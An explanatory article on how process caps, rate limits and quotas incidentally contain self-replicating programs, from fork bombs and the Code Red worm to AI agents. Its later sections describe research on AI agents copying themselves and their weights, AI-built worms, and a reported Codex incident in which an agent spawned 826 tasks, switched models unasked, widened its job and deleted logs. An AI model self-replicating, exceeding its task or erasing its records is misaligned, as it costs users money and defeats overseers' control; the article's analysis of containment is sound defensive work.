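# How platform defaults and rate limits contain self-replicating programs, from fork bombs to AI agents

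## What counts as containment by accident

A self-replicating program makes working copies of itself. Some multiply on a single computer, while others spread across networks. Computer security has mostly focused on tools people build to stop them, such as patches, filters and virus scanners. But computers and online services also have ordinary limits, such as caps on how many programs one user may run or how many requests one account may send. These limits can slow or stop a self-replicating program even though nobody built them for that purpose. Their effect has become a more pressing question since researchers began testing AI systems that can copy themselves.

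In October 2022, the University of Southern California capped each user of its shared research computing clusters at 64 processes (running instances of programs) on the login machines. Cannella (2022), in *Process Limits on Login Nodes*, explained that a few people with heavy workloads could make the machines slow for everyone. Cannella did not mention attacks, but the cap would also halt a fork bomb, a program that keeps starting copies of itself until the machine runs out of resources. The copies double from one to two to four, and after about six doublings the system refuses to start any more. *Overload Attacks*, a chapter of the textbook Practical UNIX & Internet Security, explains that whoever runs a fork bomb under such a cap "will use up his quota of processes, but no more". The existing copies stay until an administrator removes them, but other people can go on working. The cap also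 affects harmless software, and Cannella warned that a common numerical library for Python would exceed it and crash.

Twitter's engineers stopped a worm in September 2010 by fixing the main flaw it used, and because they did so in response to the worm, this was not containment by accident. Some users had discovered that a tweet could carry code that ran in a reader's browser, and others added code that made the reader's account repost the tweet without the reader's knowledge. According to Twitter's *All about onMouseOver incident*, the company learned of the problem at 2:54 a.m. Pacific time and had fixed the main flaw by 7:00. Krebs on Security's *Nasty Twitter Worm Outbreak* (2010) reported the repair almost at once. The company had patched the same flaw a month earlier, but an unrelated update to the site had accidentally reopened it.

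### Programs that get out of hand

Fork bombs and worms are types of runaway processes, which are programs that keep running, multiplying or spending beyond what their operator intended. These programs need not be malicious, and Dennis Ritchie, one of the creators of Unix, wrote in *On the Security of UNIX* (1977) that excessive use of disk space, files and processes "can easily occur accidentally in malfunctioning programs". Unix already capped the number of processes a user could have at one time, but it had no cap on disk space, and Ritchie considered it close to defenceless against such overuse.

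A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine or account to another without a person carrying it. *Internet Quarantine*, a 2003 study of worm containment by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, traces the word to Shoch and Hupp, two Xerox researchers who used it in 1982 for harmless maintenance programs that moved through a local network. *A Tour of the Worm*, Seeley's account of the 1988 Morris worm, distinguishes a worm, which travels as a program in its own right, from a virus, a fragment that inserts itself into other programs. The Twitter case fits the definition of a worm a little awkwardly, because a reader had to move the pointer over the tweet, though nobody decided to pass it on.

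A fork bomb never leaves its machine, so one well-placed cap there can end its growth. Because a worm spreads to other computers, the same cap can restrain only the copies on the computer where it is set.

AI agents can replicate like fork bombs or like worms. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools by software called a scaffold or harness, so that it can act over many steps on its own. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents with two tools, one for issuing commands to a cluster of computers and one for recording past commands and their results. Before each command, the model had to write down what it understood, what it did not yet know and what it planned to do next. These agents started extra copies of themselves inside the cluster, much as a fork bomb multiplies inside one machine. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*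 (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that broke into other machines and installed copies there, which is how a worm spreads.

### Defaults, quotas and rate limits

A default is the setting that applies when nobody has chosen another. On the computer laboratory machines of the University of Minnesota's College of Science and Engineering, a session starts with a limit of 1,000 processes, which the user can raise to 5,000, according to CSE Labs' *Updated Service*. Linux can also cap the number of processes in a group, but the Linux kernel documentation's *Process Number Controller* gives "no limit" as the default for every new group. This mechanism therefore doesn't contain a new group's processes until somebody sets a cap on that group or on one above it in the hierarchy.

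A quota is a cap on a total, such as the number of processes, machines or dollars. A rate limit is a cap on how many actions are allowed in a given time. Companies sometimes call both of them quotas. Google Cloud, which rents out computing, uses "allocation quota" for a cap on things like the number of virtual machines (simulated computers that customers rent), and "rate quota" for a cap on requests per minute or per day. A customer who has used up an allocation quota gets nothing more until they delete something or Google raises the cap, while one who has used up a rate quota only has to wait for the next minute or day.

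Services commonly enforce rate limits with a token bucket. Each account has a bucket of tokens, each request uses one, and a request fails if none are left. The service adds tokens at a steady rate, up to a fixed maximum.

Suppose the bucket holds 10 tokens and gains 1 a second. A program that finds it full can make 10 requests at once. The eleventh fails. From then on one request succeeds each second, whether the program sends two a second or two thousand. Starting from a full bucket, the largest number of requests that can succeed in *t* seconds is therefore

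10 + 1 × *t*

which comes to 70 in the first minute and 3,610 in the first hour. For a bucket of size *B* that gains *r* tokens a second, the ceiling is *B* + *rt*. The size of the bucket governs the opening burst, and over any long period the refill rate governs nearly everything. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, accordingly calls the first the burst rate and the second the sustained rate.

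These numbers are realistic. AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API*, which covers requests to the company's service for renting virtual machines, lists several types of request with this bucket of 10 and refill of 1. It gives the performance of the service and "fair usage" for all customers as the reasons for the limits. AWS counts requests separately for each account in each geographical region. Every limit is counted per some unit like this. The cap at Southern California applies to a user and the one at Minnesota to a login session, so two caps with the same number can differ a good deal in what they hold back.

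Some settings act as rate limits even though they aren't called that. Certain AI agents wake at a fixed interval, the "heartbeat", to read their messages and do scheduled work. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) measured how quickly a malicious message passed between such agents and identified the heartbeat as the main limit on its speed, because an infected agent passes the message on only at its next scheduled turn. This protection is weak, since with short intervals the message could reach every connected agent within minutes.

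The last term is chokepoint, which means a place that many copies must pass through and that one party can close or narrow. Twitter's website was a chokepoint for the 2010 worm. Every copy depended on the same pages, so a single repair reached them all.

### Four ways an outbreak can end

Incidental containment occurs when a limit or change made for another reason slows or stops a program's spread. General hardening is a change to a default that is meant to improve security but isn't aimed at one particular program. Targeted defence is a patch, filter or clean-up tool written against one particular program. An emergency shutdown cuts off a whole service or network to stop an outbreak.

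A program can also stall under its own load without anyone intervening. The Morris worm, for example, made so many copies of itself that many machines became unusable. A fork bomb does the same to a machine without a process cap. It stops growing with or without the cap, but the cap keeps the machine working for everyone else.

Moore and colleagues classify measures by their effect on the spread. "Prevention" shrinks the population of vulnerable machines, "treatment" repairs or disinfects machines, and "containment" blocks traffic between infected machines and healthy ones. The four endings instead classify measures by the purpose of the people behind them, so measures with the same effect can belong to different endings. For example, a rate limit on new connections hampers a worm in the same way whatever the reason for imposing it. Moore and colleagues discuss a proposal by the researcher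 Williamson to impose one on every computer in order to slow worms. If an administrator imposed the same limit to save bandwidth, any slowing of a worm would be incidental.

Evidence about purpose therefore has to come from documents, preferably ones written at the time. Minnesota's process limit works much like Southern California's, but CSE Labs says the Minnesota limit is there to prevent fork bombs. That makes it general hardening, since the notice is about fork bombs as a class rather than a particular one. Dates also help, because a cap set years before a worm appeared cannot have been a response to that worm, though it may have been a response to earlier ones.

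Classifying a case requires evidence of the measure's effect as well as its purpose. The existence of a limit during an outbreak does not show that it contained anything. Evidence of incidental containment would be refused requests, a number of copies that levels off at the cap, or a fall in the spread that coincides with an unrelated change and no patch. For general hardening, the best evidence is a comparison of machines with the new default and machines with the old one, together with an announcement that gives security as the reason. A targeted defence is usually the easiest to identify, since the people who write a patch say which flaw it closes. The patch's release date is still weak evidence of its effect because, as Moore and colleagues point out, an update usually takes days to prepare and people may install it much later. The spread should fall as the patch reaches machines.

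Emergency shutdowns leave timestamped outage notices, and the useful test is whether the program starts spreading again when the service returns. The sign of choking is overloaded machines with no cap in effect.

Many outbreaks will fit more than one class. In 2014, self-spreading tweets hit TweetDeck, a Twitter application. A first fix fell short, and the company took the service down for about an hour before restoring it with a fix it had verified, according to eWeek's *TweetDeck Hit by XSS Vulnerability*. The response was both a shutdown and a targeted defence, and counting it under only one of these would distort any tally of what works.

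The line between incidental containment and deliberate protection is also less sharp than the definitions suggest. Google Cloud justifies its quotas as a way to keep usage fair, but also as a way to prevent services from being overloaded. Runaway programs can cause such overloads. Ritchie discussed process caps in a paper on security, though he worried mostly about accidents. The people who set such limits often expected programs that use too many resources, so the containment is accidental only in that they did not have replicating programs in mind.

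### Two kinds of AI replicator

For AI agents, it also matters who can run the underlying language model. A language model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and running a capable model takes specialised processors called GPUs. Some companies keep their weights private and let customers send requests to the model over the internet. Other developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model.

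A hosted-model replicator copies its instructions and files but relies on a company's service to run the model. A weight-based replicator copies the model itself and runs it on the machines it reaches. Zhang and colleagues tested both, although their formal definition of self-replication mentions only copying that includes the weights. In their experiments, a new copy consisted of the agent software and its configuration when the model was private, and included the weights when the model was published. They gave each published model four large GPUs and 256 gibibytes of memory, while an agent on a private model needed only 32 gibibytes and no GPU.

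A hosted-model replicator needs a working account with the model company for every step of its reasoning, so the company's rate limits, spending caps and suspensions can restrict each copy. A weight-based replicator needs no such account, so the remaining limits are the hardware it can obtain, the difficulty of moving very large files, and the restrictions imposed by the networks and platforms it passes through.

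Air and colleagues encountered the same difference between private and published models. The private models in their tests could not transfer their own weights, so the researchers had them copy a published model instead. A completed copy of this kind has no outside dependencies, and there is no single point at which to contain it.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm on a published model and tested it in an isolated network. They call a model company's refusals and rate limits "structurally irrelevant" to it. Some of its copies ran on devices too small for a language model and sent their queries to infected machines with GPUs. Those copies depend on a model elsewhere, but no company controls access to it, so they belong with the weight-based kind. Guan and colleagues recommend wider use of network isolation to slow such worms,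 so their claim of irrelevance doesn't extend to limits in general.

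## How a limit changes the growth of a replicating program

Whether a limit stops a replicating program or only slows it depends on how many new copies each copy makes before somebody removes it. Epidemiologists have equations for the same question about infectious diseases. Security researchers applied them to worms in detail after July 2001, when the Code Red worm infected almost 360,000 web servers in fourteen hours.

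The Code Red worm exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Each copy picked internet addresses at random and tried to break into any machine it found there, a method called scanning. Most addresses had no vulnerable machine, so each copy needed many attempts to make another.

### Growth without a limit

Let *N* be the number of vulnerable machines and *I* the number infected so far. The internet had 2^32 possible addresses, about 4.3 billion, so a random scan hits a vulnerable machine with probability *p* = *N* / 2^32. A copy that makes *s* scans a second finds *b* = *s* × *p* vulnerable machines a second. Some of these already carry the worm, and the share that do not is 1 − *I*/*N*. Multiplying by the number of copies gives the growth of the whole outbreak:

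d*I*/d*t* = *b* *I* (1 − *I*/*N*)

This is the logistic equation. While the worm is rare, the last factor is close to 1 and the number of copies grows exponentially, doubling every 0.69/*b* seconds. As the worm spreads, more of its scans reach machines that already have it, so growth slows.

Code Red had 360,000 vulnerable machines among 2^32 addresses, so *p* was about 0.000084, or one address in 11,930. *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005) uses a scan rate of 6 a second. At that rate, each copy initially finds about 1.8 victims an hour, and the infected population doubles in about 23 minutes. Starting from one machine, the worm reaches half of the vulnerable machines in roughly seven hours.

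Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, estimated the same growth rate from different evidence, hourly counts of the worm's probes at one organisation, the Chemical Abstracts Service. A logistic curve with 1.8 new victims per copy per hour fitted the counts reasonably well. The data are too rough to support such close agreement between the two estimates. When Moore and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red, they assumed 10 scans a second, which would mean 3 victims per copy per hour and a doubling time of 14 minutes. According to Staniford and colleagues, the worm had almost run out of new machines a few hours before a timer in its code stopped it at midnight UTC.

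The worm survived on some infected machines with wrong clocks, and on 1 August it began to spread again. The code was the same, but each copy now found only about 0.7 victims an hour. Staniford and colleagues concluded that administrators had repaired more than half of the vulnerable machines by then. Because *b* is the product of *s* and *p*, a lower scan rate would have slowed the early growth just as much as having fewer vulnerable machines did. August therefore shows roughly how the worm would have spread if a limit had cut every copy's scanning by 60 percent. Staniford (2001) told a security mailing list in *CRv2 August 1st dynamics* that by the evening of 1 August the worm had "pretty much saturated" the machines still open to it.

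### What a rate limit leaves to the cleaners

People also clean infected machines or switch them off. If a fraction *g* of the infected machines drops out each second, the equation becomes

d*I*/d*t* = *b* *I* (1 − *I*/*N*) − *g* *I*

While the worm is rare, the number of copies grows at the rate *b* − *g*, and it shrinks if *g* is larger than *b*. A copy survives for *L* = 1/*g* seconds on average and finds *b* victims in each of those seconds. The reproduction number, which is the average number of new copies that one copy makes before its removal, is therefore

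*R* = *b* / *g* = *s* × *L* × *p*

An outbreak can take off only if *R* is above 1. In this version of the equation, cleaned machines can be reinfected, and an outbreak that takes off settles at *N*(1 − 1/*R*) infected machines. If cleaning also closes the flaw, the worm eventually runs short of targets, but *R* must still be above 1 for the outbreak to take off.

The product *s* × *L* is the number of scans that a copy makes in its lifetime. A rate limit lowers *s* but does not change *L*. If every machine on the internet had allowed only one scan a second, Code Red would have doubled every 2.3 hours instead of every 23 minutes, and taken about 42 hours instead of seven to reach half of its targets. To make it die out, people would still have had to clean each machine within 3.3 hours on average, because a copy needs that long to make 11,930 scans at that speed.

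| Scans allowed per copy | Doubling time with no cleaning | Average cleaning time below which the worm dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 6 a second | 23 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 1 a second | 2.3 hours | 3.3 hours |
| 1 every 10 seconds | 23 hours | 33 hours |
| 1 every 2 minutes | 11 days | 17 days |

Cleaning in 2001 was far too slow for the upper rows. Moore and colleagues report that most machines took sixteen days to get the repair and thousands still lacked it after six weeks. At that pace, a rate limit would have had to hold each copy to about one new address every two minutes.

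The delay is still useful if someone is preparing a response. Moore and colleagues simulated filters that recognise a worm's traffic and block it everywhere at once. Against a worm making 10 scans a second, the filters had to start within two hours to keep infections to about 1 percent of vulnerable machines. Against one making 100 scans a second, they had to start within 18 minutes, and 10 percent were still infected. A limit that slows a worm tenfold gives people ten times as long to write the filter. Slowness also helped against the Blaster worm, although no limit had slowed it. Blaster scanned slowly enough for people to take significant countermeasures before the infection peaked, according to *Emulating sequential scanning worms on the DETER testbed*.

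### A cap on the total number of attempts

Capping the total number of scans each copy can make limits the product *s* × *L* directly, so the worm's speed no longer matters. With a cap of *M* scans, each copy produces at most *M* × *p* new copies on average. Sellke and colleagues proved that a randomly scanning worm is certain to die out if and only if *M* is no more than 1/*p*, which is about 11,930 scans for Code Red.

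Their proof models the outbreak as a branching process, in which each copy independently produces a random number of copies in the next generation. With a cap of 10,000 scans per copy, each copy of Code Red produces 0.84 new copies on average. A hundred initial copies would produce about 84, then 70, then 59. Adding up all the generations gives 1/(1 − 0.84), so the outbreak ends after an average of about six infections per initial copy, including that copy.

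Sellke and colleagues calculated that an outbreak starting from ten machines would infect 58 on average and had a 99 percent chance of staying below 360. A thousand simulated outbreaks agreed closely with the theory, but individual outbreaks varied a lot. One ended at 55 machines and another at about 300, although the larger one had fewer than 30 active at any moment.

These results depend on the cap being some way below the threshold. With a cap of 11,900 scans, the worm would still die out, but only after an average of about 390 infections per initial copy. The threshold also depends on how many machines have the flaw. If ten times as many had been vulnerable, the threshold would have been 1,193 scans, and under the cap of 10,000 each copy would have made about eight others. An administrator who sets a quota for ordinary reasons doesn't know *p* for a worm that nobody has written yet, so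 whether the quota falls below the threshold is largely luck.

Simulations by Moore and colleagues confirm the threshold, though they were not designed to test it. They modelled blacklisting, in which every other machine starts to ignore an infected one a fixed time after its infection. Blacklisting contained a worm that made 10 scans a second if the delay was less than 20 minutes. A copy makes 12,000 scans in that time, almost exactly 1/*p*. With any longer delay, the worm would eventually have reached every vulnerable machine.

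A lifetime cap must not reset while a copy is still running. In the scheme that Sellke and colleagues propose, a machine that reaches its cap goes offline for a thorough check, and administrators check all the others before the counters reset at the end of a period such as a month. Without those checks, every surviving copy would get a new allowance of 10,000 scans each month. Code Red could use that up in half an hour, and the infected population would grow about sixfold every month instead of dying out. Many ordinary quotas renew without such checks, so over a long period they work as slow rate limits.

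A monthly cap of 5,000 different addresses per machine would have stopped none of the 1,645 machines in the one set of records that Sellke and colleagues examined. Over 30 days, 97 percent of those machines, all at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, contacted fewer than 100 addresses, and the busiest contacted about 4,000. The same cap would have given a 95 percent chance of holding a Code Red outbreak that began on ten machines to 27. A rate limit that contained the worm as well would restrict users far more. Spread evenly over a month, 5,000 addresses come to about one every nine minutes, which is too slow for browsing the web. People make their connections in bursts, which a monthly cap allows.

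### Copies that share one limit

In the calculations so far, each copy has its own allowance. If all copies share one allowance, growth is no longer exponential. If all copies of Code Red together had been limited to one scan a second, the worm would have gained about seven machines a day at first, however many it already had, because extra copies would only have divided the same scans among themselves.

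A programming mistake had this effect on the first version of Code Red, which appeared a week before the successful one. Its random number generator always started from the same value, so every copy tried the same addresses in the same order, mostly repeating attempts that earlier copies had made. Staniford and colleagues describe the resulting spread as linear, and this version never infected many machines.

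The same arithmetic applies to hosted-model replicators, the agents that depend on a company's model service. If all the copies share one account, its limit caps their combined usage, so additional copies slow each other down. If each copy can get a new account, the combined limit rises with the number of copies, and the population can grow exponentially again.

### The virus throttle

In *Throttling Viruses* (2002), Williamson, of Hewlett-Packard's laboratories in Bristol, proposed a rate limit on new connections. He based it on a difference in behaviour: an infected machine tries to connect to as many different machines as it can, while a healthy one connects less often and mostly returns to machines it has contacted recently. Twycross and Williamson built the system and tested it on live worms in an isolated laboratory, as described in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (2003).

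The throttle keeps a list of the last five addresses the machine contacted, and connections to these go through at once. A connection to any other address goes into a queue if the list is full. Once a second, the throttle releases the connection at the head of the queue, along with any others to the same address. Someone who opens several new sites at once has to wait a few seconds, but none of the connections fail.

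If the queue reaches 100 connections, however, the throttle blocks every further connection from the machine, so it stops copies that scan too fast as well as slowing them. A worm making 20 scans a second adds 20 connections to the queue each second while the throttle releases one, so the queue should fill in a little over five seconds. Twycross and Williamson measured 5.4 seconds, during which five connections got out. The Nimda worm, which scanned faster, was blocked after a quarter of a second and made one connection. At 6 scans a second, Code Red would have filled the queue in about 20 seconds, after reaching about 25 addresses, far fewer than the nearly 12,000 it needed to find a victim.

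A worm that scans less than once a second never builds up a queue. Even if every machine on the network had the throttle, such a worm with Code Red's targets could still double about every two and a half hours. Sellke and colleagues make this objection to rate limits in general. They report that Wong's group studied limits at single machines, local networks and core routers, and found that they worked well against fast worms but poorly against slow ones. Moore and colleagues estimated that the throttle, on every machine, could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten but would leave its growth exponential. That estimate fits the one-a-second release well, but it leaves out the cut-off at 100, which Twycross and Williamson added when they built the system.

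Several researchers at the laboratory ran the throttle on their own machines and reported no problems. Twycross and Williamson also replayed a large amount of traffic recorded on the company's network through a simulated throttle. Most of it passed without delay, and the throttle never flagged legitimate traffic as a worm. These were preliminary results from the inventors' own company, and a busy server or a modern web page that loads from dozens of addresses would be a harder test.

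Wong, Bielski and colleagues independently compared several rate-limiting schemes in *Empirical Analysis of Rate Limiting Mechanisms* (2005), using records of normal and attack traffic from a sizeable network. Schemes based on the domain name system, the internet's directory of names and addresses, had substantially lower error rates than the others. People usually reach a site by its name, so their software looks up the address first. A worm that picks addresses at random does no lookup, so limiting only connections made without one affects the worm much more than the user.

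### Limits on only some machines

The throttle restrains a worm's spread from an infected machine but does not keep the worm out, so installing it mostly protects other people. Its effect on an outbreak therefore depends on how many machines have it. Twycross and Williamson tested this by releasing Nimda on a network of sixteen machines, repeating each experiment ten times.

Without throttles, Nimda infected all sixteen machines in just over 20 minutes. With throttles on a quarter or half of the machines, it took slightly less time, presumably by chance, since throttles don't help a worm spread. With throttles on three quarters, it infected about half of the machines in the first 20 minutes and had not reached all sixteen after 70. When every machine had a throttle, it did not spread at all. The worm's network traffic fell even with fewer machines throttled, by about a quarter with throttles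 on a quarter of the machines and by more than half with throttles on half.

The growth equation helps explain why a limit is much less effective when it covers only some machines. Suppose half of the machines Code Red can infect are limited to one scan a second, while the rest scan at 6 a second. The average is 3.5 scans a second, and the worm doubles every 39 minutes instead of every 23. If the limit covers nine machines in ten, the worm doubles about every 90 minutes. Covering the last tenth adds another 46 minutes, more than covering the first half did, because the few unrestricted machines were doing much of the scanning.

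Stopping the outbreak altogether is harder still. A copy of Code Red that ran for sixteen days at 6 scans a second would reach about 700 vulnerable machines. So even a limit that blocked every scan from the machines it covered would have to cover all but about one in 700 vulnerable machines.

Moore and colleagues found that where a defence sits in the network matters more than how many organisations take part. They simulated content filters rather than rate limits, but both can act only on traffic that passes through them. The simulation used a map of the internet from the day of the Code Red outbreak, and the filters started after two hours. When three quarters of customer networks filtered traffic at their borders, the worm could still infect more than a quarter of vulnerable machines within a day. Filters at the 40 best-connected internet providers kept it below 5 percent, because most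 routes between vulnerable machines passed through a few large providers. The ten largest alone were on 88 percent of those routes.

Even filters at the top 100 providers failed to contain faster worms. A worm making 100 scans a second still infected at least 18 percent of the vulnerable machines, no matter how quickly the filters started. About 1 percent of the routes between those machines avoided the filters, and a worm that fast could keep spreading along them.

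### Where the model misleads

All the thresholds above are for a worm that chooses its targets at random from the whole internet. Code Red II, a worm unrelated to Code Red that appeared in August 2001, did so only one time in eight. Otherwise it picked addresses close to its own, and three times in eight it stayed within the same block of 65,536 addresses. Vulnerable machines are often clustered, for instance in one company's network. If such a block contained 100 of them, a scan inside it would be 18 times as likely to succeed as a random one, and a copy would need only about 655 local scans to find a victim. A cap of 10,000 scans would then let the worm spread through the whole block, even though the same cap would stop Code Red on the wider internet.

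Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is for the model. Moore and colleagues say a worm with preferred targets can be modeled simply by using a larger *b*. Staniford and colleagues consider local scanning much harder to model, because the density of vulnerable machines varies so much from place to place. A larger *b* may be good enough for estimating the average speed of an outbreak, but it is a poor predictor of whether a cap will work, since the worm can be above the threshold in one network and below it in the next. The journal version of Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi's paper (2008) extended the branching model to worms that prefer some targets.

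A program that already knows where its targets are, such as an email worm that reads the address book, may need only a handful of attempts per new copy, so a cap in the thousands would not contain it. The same would be true of an AI agent that picks its targets carefully. In general, a cap's effect depends on how many actions of the capped kind a copy can take in its life and how likely each one is to produce another copy. An agent that makes few connections may still need hundreds of requests to a language model for every copy it creates, so a cap on those requests could bring *R* below 1 where a cap on connections would not.

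The equations also treat all copies as alike. Staniford and colleagues acknowledge that a constant *b* is an approximation, since machines differ in speed and connection quality. Early growth depends on the average scan rate, and a few fast machines can account for most of that average. If a limit held 99 copies in every 100 to one scan a second and the remaining copy made 501, the average would be 6, and Code Red would double every 23 minutes, as it would without a limit. Someone who measured a typical machine would see one scan a second and wrongly conclude that the limit was working well.

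Chance matters most at the beginning, when there are few copies. In 100 simulations of a worm like Code Red, Moore and colleagues found that it infected an average of 55 percent of vulnerable machines within four hours, but more than 80 percent in the fastest 5 percent of outbreaks. They judged each defence by the level of infection that 95 percent of outbreaks stayed below, because they thought a defence designed for the average outbreak would regularly fail.

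## Process quotas, fork bombs and agents that start other agents

A fork bomb is a program that creates copies of itself in a loop, and every copy does the same. On Unix and Linux, it does this with a system call named fork. The call normally succeeds on the first try, whereas Code Red needed thousands of attempts to find one vulnerable machine.

A fork bomb usually uses up the supply of process numbers first. Linux gives every process and every thread (a strand of work inside a process) a number from a fixed stock, traditionally 32,768, and when the stock runs out, no new process or thread can start. The Linux kernel documentation calls these numbers a fundamental resource because a program can easily use them up without reaching any memory limit. Processor time also runs short, because ordinary programs have to compete for it with thousands of busy copies.

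Killing a fork bomb's copies one by one rarely works. The tools for listing and killing processes are programs themselves, and a machine at its process limit can't start them. Even if an administrator has a working tool, each kill frees only one slot, and a surviving copy that is still calling fork fills it at once. The administrator has to block new processes first. On Linux, they can do this by limiting the group of processes that contains the bomb to fewer than are already running. The existing copies stay, but they can't start new ones, so the kills begin to reduce the total.

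### What the limits count

Linux can cap the number of processes in two ways. The older limit, RLIMIT_NPROC, counts all of a user's processes and threads on the machine. The newer one, the pids control group, counts those in a defined group, whoever owns them. When either limit is reached, fork returns an error and existing processes keep running. RLIMIT_NPROC doesn't apply to root, the administrator's account, but the control group limit does.

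Applying a limit to the wrong unit can break harmless software. OpenVPN, a program for private network connections, shipped with RLIMIT_NPROC set to 10 for its service. In *systemd*, a bug report to the project, a user called berni described this as the "wrong knob" because people who ran several instances hit the limit. The instances all counted toward one user's limit, although the setting looked like it applied to each service separately.

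Control groups can be nested, and a process is subject to the strictest cap among the groups that contain it. In the kernel documentation's example, a parent group has a cap of 2 and the group inside it has none, but the inner group still can't start a third process. The kernel also counts refused starts for each group, so an administrator can check whether a cap blocked anything.

Linux sets the default RLIMIT_NPROC according to memory, at roughly 60,000 on a machine with 16 gigabytes. On a system with only 32,768 process IDs, a fork bomb uses them all before it gets near that limit, so the default gives no protection. The more useful default comes from systemd, the program that starts and supervises services on most Linux systems. It counts each service's tasks (processes and threads) unless someone turns the counting off, according to Arch Linux's *systemd-system.conf*, and its TasksMax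 setting caps them. Standard systemd allows each service 15 percent of the system-wide maximum. AlmaLinux 10, a Linux distribution for servers, raises this to 80 percent.

Containers, the isolated environments in which many server programs run, also use control groups. Docker and Kubernetes set no process cap unless an operator configures one, so their containers are limited only by whatever cap the host system sets. Podman, a tool similar to Docker, limits each container to 2,048 processes by default.

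### Twelve doublings

Until January 2016, systemd allowed each user 4,096 tasks by default. A fork bomb that starts as one process and keeps doubling would hit that cap on its twelfth doubling, slightly short of 4,096 copies because the user's other programs also count. Further calls to fork then fail, but the existing copies keep calling it and take up processor time until somebody removes them. How well other people can work in the meantime depends partly on whether the machine divides processor time among users or among processes.

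The table compares the defaults that systemd and its distributors have used, on a system with 32,768 numbers.

| Default cap | Doublings needed to reach it | Share of numbers left for everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 512 per service | 9 | 98% |
| 4,096 per user | 12 | 88% |
| 4,915 per service (15%) | 13 | 85% |
| 12,288 per user | 14 | 63% |
| 26,214 per service (80%) | 15 | 20% |
| No cap | 15 | none |

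A stricter cap stops a fork bomb only a fraction of a second sooner, since the last few doublings happen that quickly. It is useful because it leaves more of the machine for other programs. With a cap of 12,288 per user, three users running fork bombs could together exhaust the machine, as could two services with a cap of 80 percent each.

### Why maintainers loosened the caps

Each increase followed complaints from people whose ordinary software had stopped working. The first default for services, 512, caused out-of-resources errors in Docker, as Döring (2016) reported in *[docker] systemd unit file should define TasksMax > 512*. After a complaint that the cap of 4,096 for users was too low, Poettering (2016) tripled it to 12,288 in *logind,machined*, a change to systemd's code. The same change doubled the cap for containers to about 16,000 to keep it above the one for users.

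Even a limit of 4,915 was too low for some machines that build software packages. Orón Martínez's *worker*, a change to the build system at the software company Collabora, overrode the default after builds failed while unpacking a compiler. All the builds on a machine ran in the same control group and shared its allowance. CentOS's *pid1* (2018), the patch that introduced the 80 percent figure, described it as "hopefully high enough even for the very big deployments". Ubuntu's maintainers at one point dropped the default cap on services altogether.

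These records probably make the caps look worse than they were, because people file bug reports when a limit crashes their build but have no reason to tell systemd's maintainers when it stops a faulty script that they then fix. Still, the complaints show why a single limit for all machines tends to rise over time. A busy build server can legitimately need more processes than it takes for a fork bomb to make a small machine unusable.

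### The Codex case

Some AI agents can start other agents, much as a process starts another process. A coding agent with a large job may hand parts of it to sub-agents, each of which holds its own exchange with the model. What they use up is mainly tokens, the fragments of text by which model companies measure and charge for use. (The tokens in a token bucket are unrelated.)

*OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports a case involving Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On 10 July 2026, a user asked it to check the interface of one part of a product. The agent created 826 child tasks, switched to a more capable model without asking, and extended the job to servers, login systems, audits and release work. The estimated cost was $78,000, or about $94 per task. The user had not turned on any spending protections, and Cross writes that there was no limit on recursion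 or steps.

The evidence for this secondary report is thin, with no first-hand account or confirmation from OpenAI. The agent reportedly deleted most of its logs, and the roughly 2,550 conversation records that survived show when and how tasks ran but not their content. The figures are also hard to reconcile. One group of 104 child tasks supposedly logged 147.9 billion tokens. Those tasks alone would have cost around $320,000 at the average rate Tom's Hardware reported for another heavy Codex user, about $2.16 per million tokens. The counters may have included text that the model reread many times, for which companies charge much less, but the $78,000 remains a rough estimate.

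A depth limit might not have helped, because it stops sub-agents from starting their own sub-agents, and Cross's account suggests that one agent created all 826 tasks directly. A cap on the total number of tasks would have worked either way.

### Caps on turns, depth and number

Toolkits for building agents have long capped the number of steps an agent may take. In 2025, LangGraph ended a run with an error after 25 steps by default, and OpenAI's Agents SDK did so after 10 turns, where a turn is one call to the model and any tool use that follows. CrewAI instead told an agent at its limit to give its best answer. Developers can raise all of these limits, but how many do is unknown because, as Khan (2026) notes in *Token Budgets*, nobody has published a representative survey of the agents in use.

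A cap on each agent's turns does not limit the total number of turns if agents can start other agents. Suppose each agent may take 25 turns and start 10 sub-agents, and sub-agents may be nested three levels deep. One prompt could then produce 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 sub-agents. Together with the original agent, they could take 27,775 turns without exceeding any of these limits.

A cap on the number of agents also doesn't limit how much each one uses. *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens* (rulestack, November 2026) describes a single prompt to Anthropic's coding agent that ran for 23 hours. Many process caps would have allowed a hundred times as many long-lived sub-agents as the 22 that used 2.34 billion of those tokens, about 106 million each.

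A process cap limits how many copies exist at one time, and a copy that exits makes room for another. This is enough to protect a machine, because a process that has ended no longer uses any resources. An agent, however, still has to be paid for after it finishes. If a system allowed only six sub-agents at once, 826 could still run one after another, so the cap would limit the rate of spending but not the total.

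Caps on turns are also much less effective if something restarts the agent. Codex has a "goal mode" that starts the model again 0.03 seconds after each turn ends, according to *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day*, by the software company Relux Works. In the company's archive of 3,808 sessions, the 52 that used this mode accounted for half of all input tokens. Much of that input came from the agent repeatedly checking whether another job had finished and rereading its long history each time.

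### One budget for the whole family

Khan collected 110 public reports of budget problems from 21 open-source agent projects, of which 63 were confirmed cases of overspending between 2023 and 2026. The largest group, 27 reports, involved repeated retries, while 12 involved having no spending cap and 11 involved delegation to sub-agents. Two people who sorted the reports by cause agreed only moderately. Khan searched for projects with such problems, so the collection shows that they recur but not how common they are. The reported Codex bill was 36 times the largest loss in the collection, which was about $2,150.

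Vaughan (2026), a blogger who writes about Codex, gives an example from Khan's catalogue in which three sub-agents each spend the parent's full budget, because the framework passes the budget on without deducting anything. If the parent's budget is $10, the three sub-agents can spend $30 in total. The kernel's nested groups prevent this kind of overrun.

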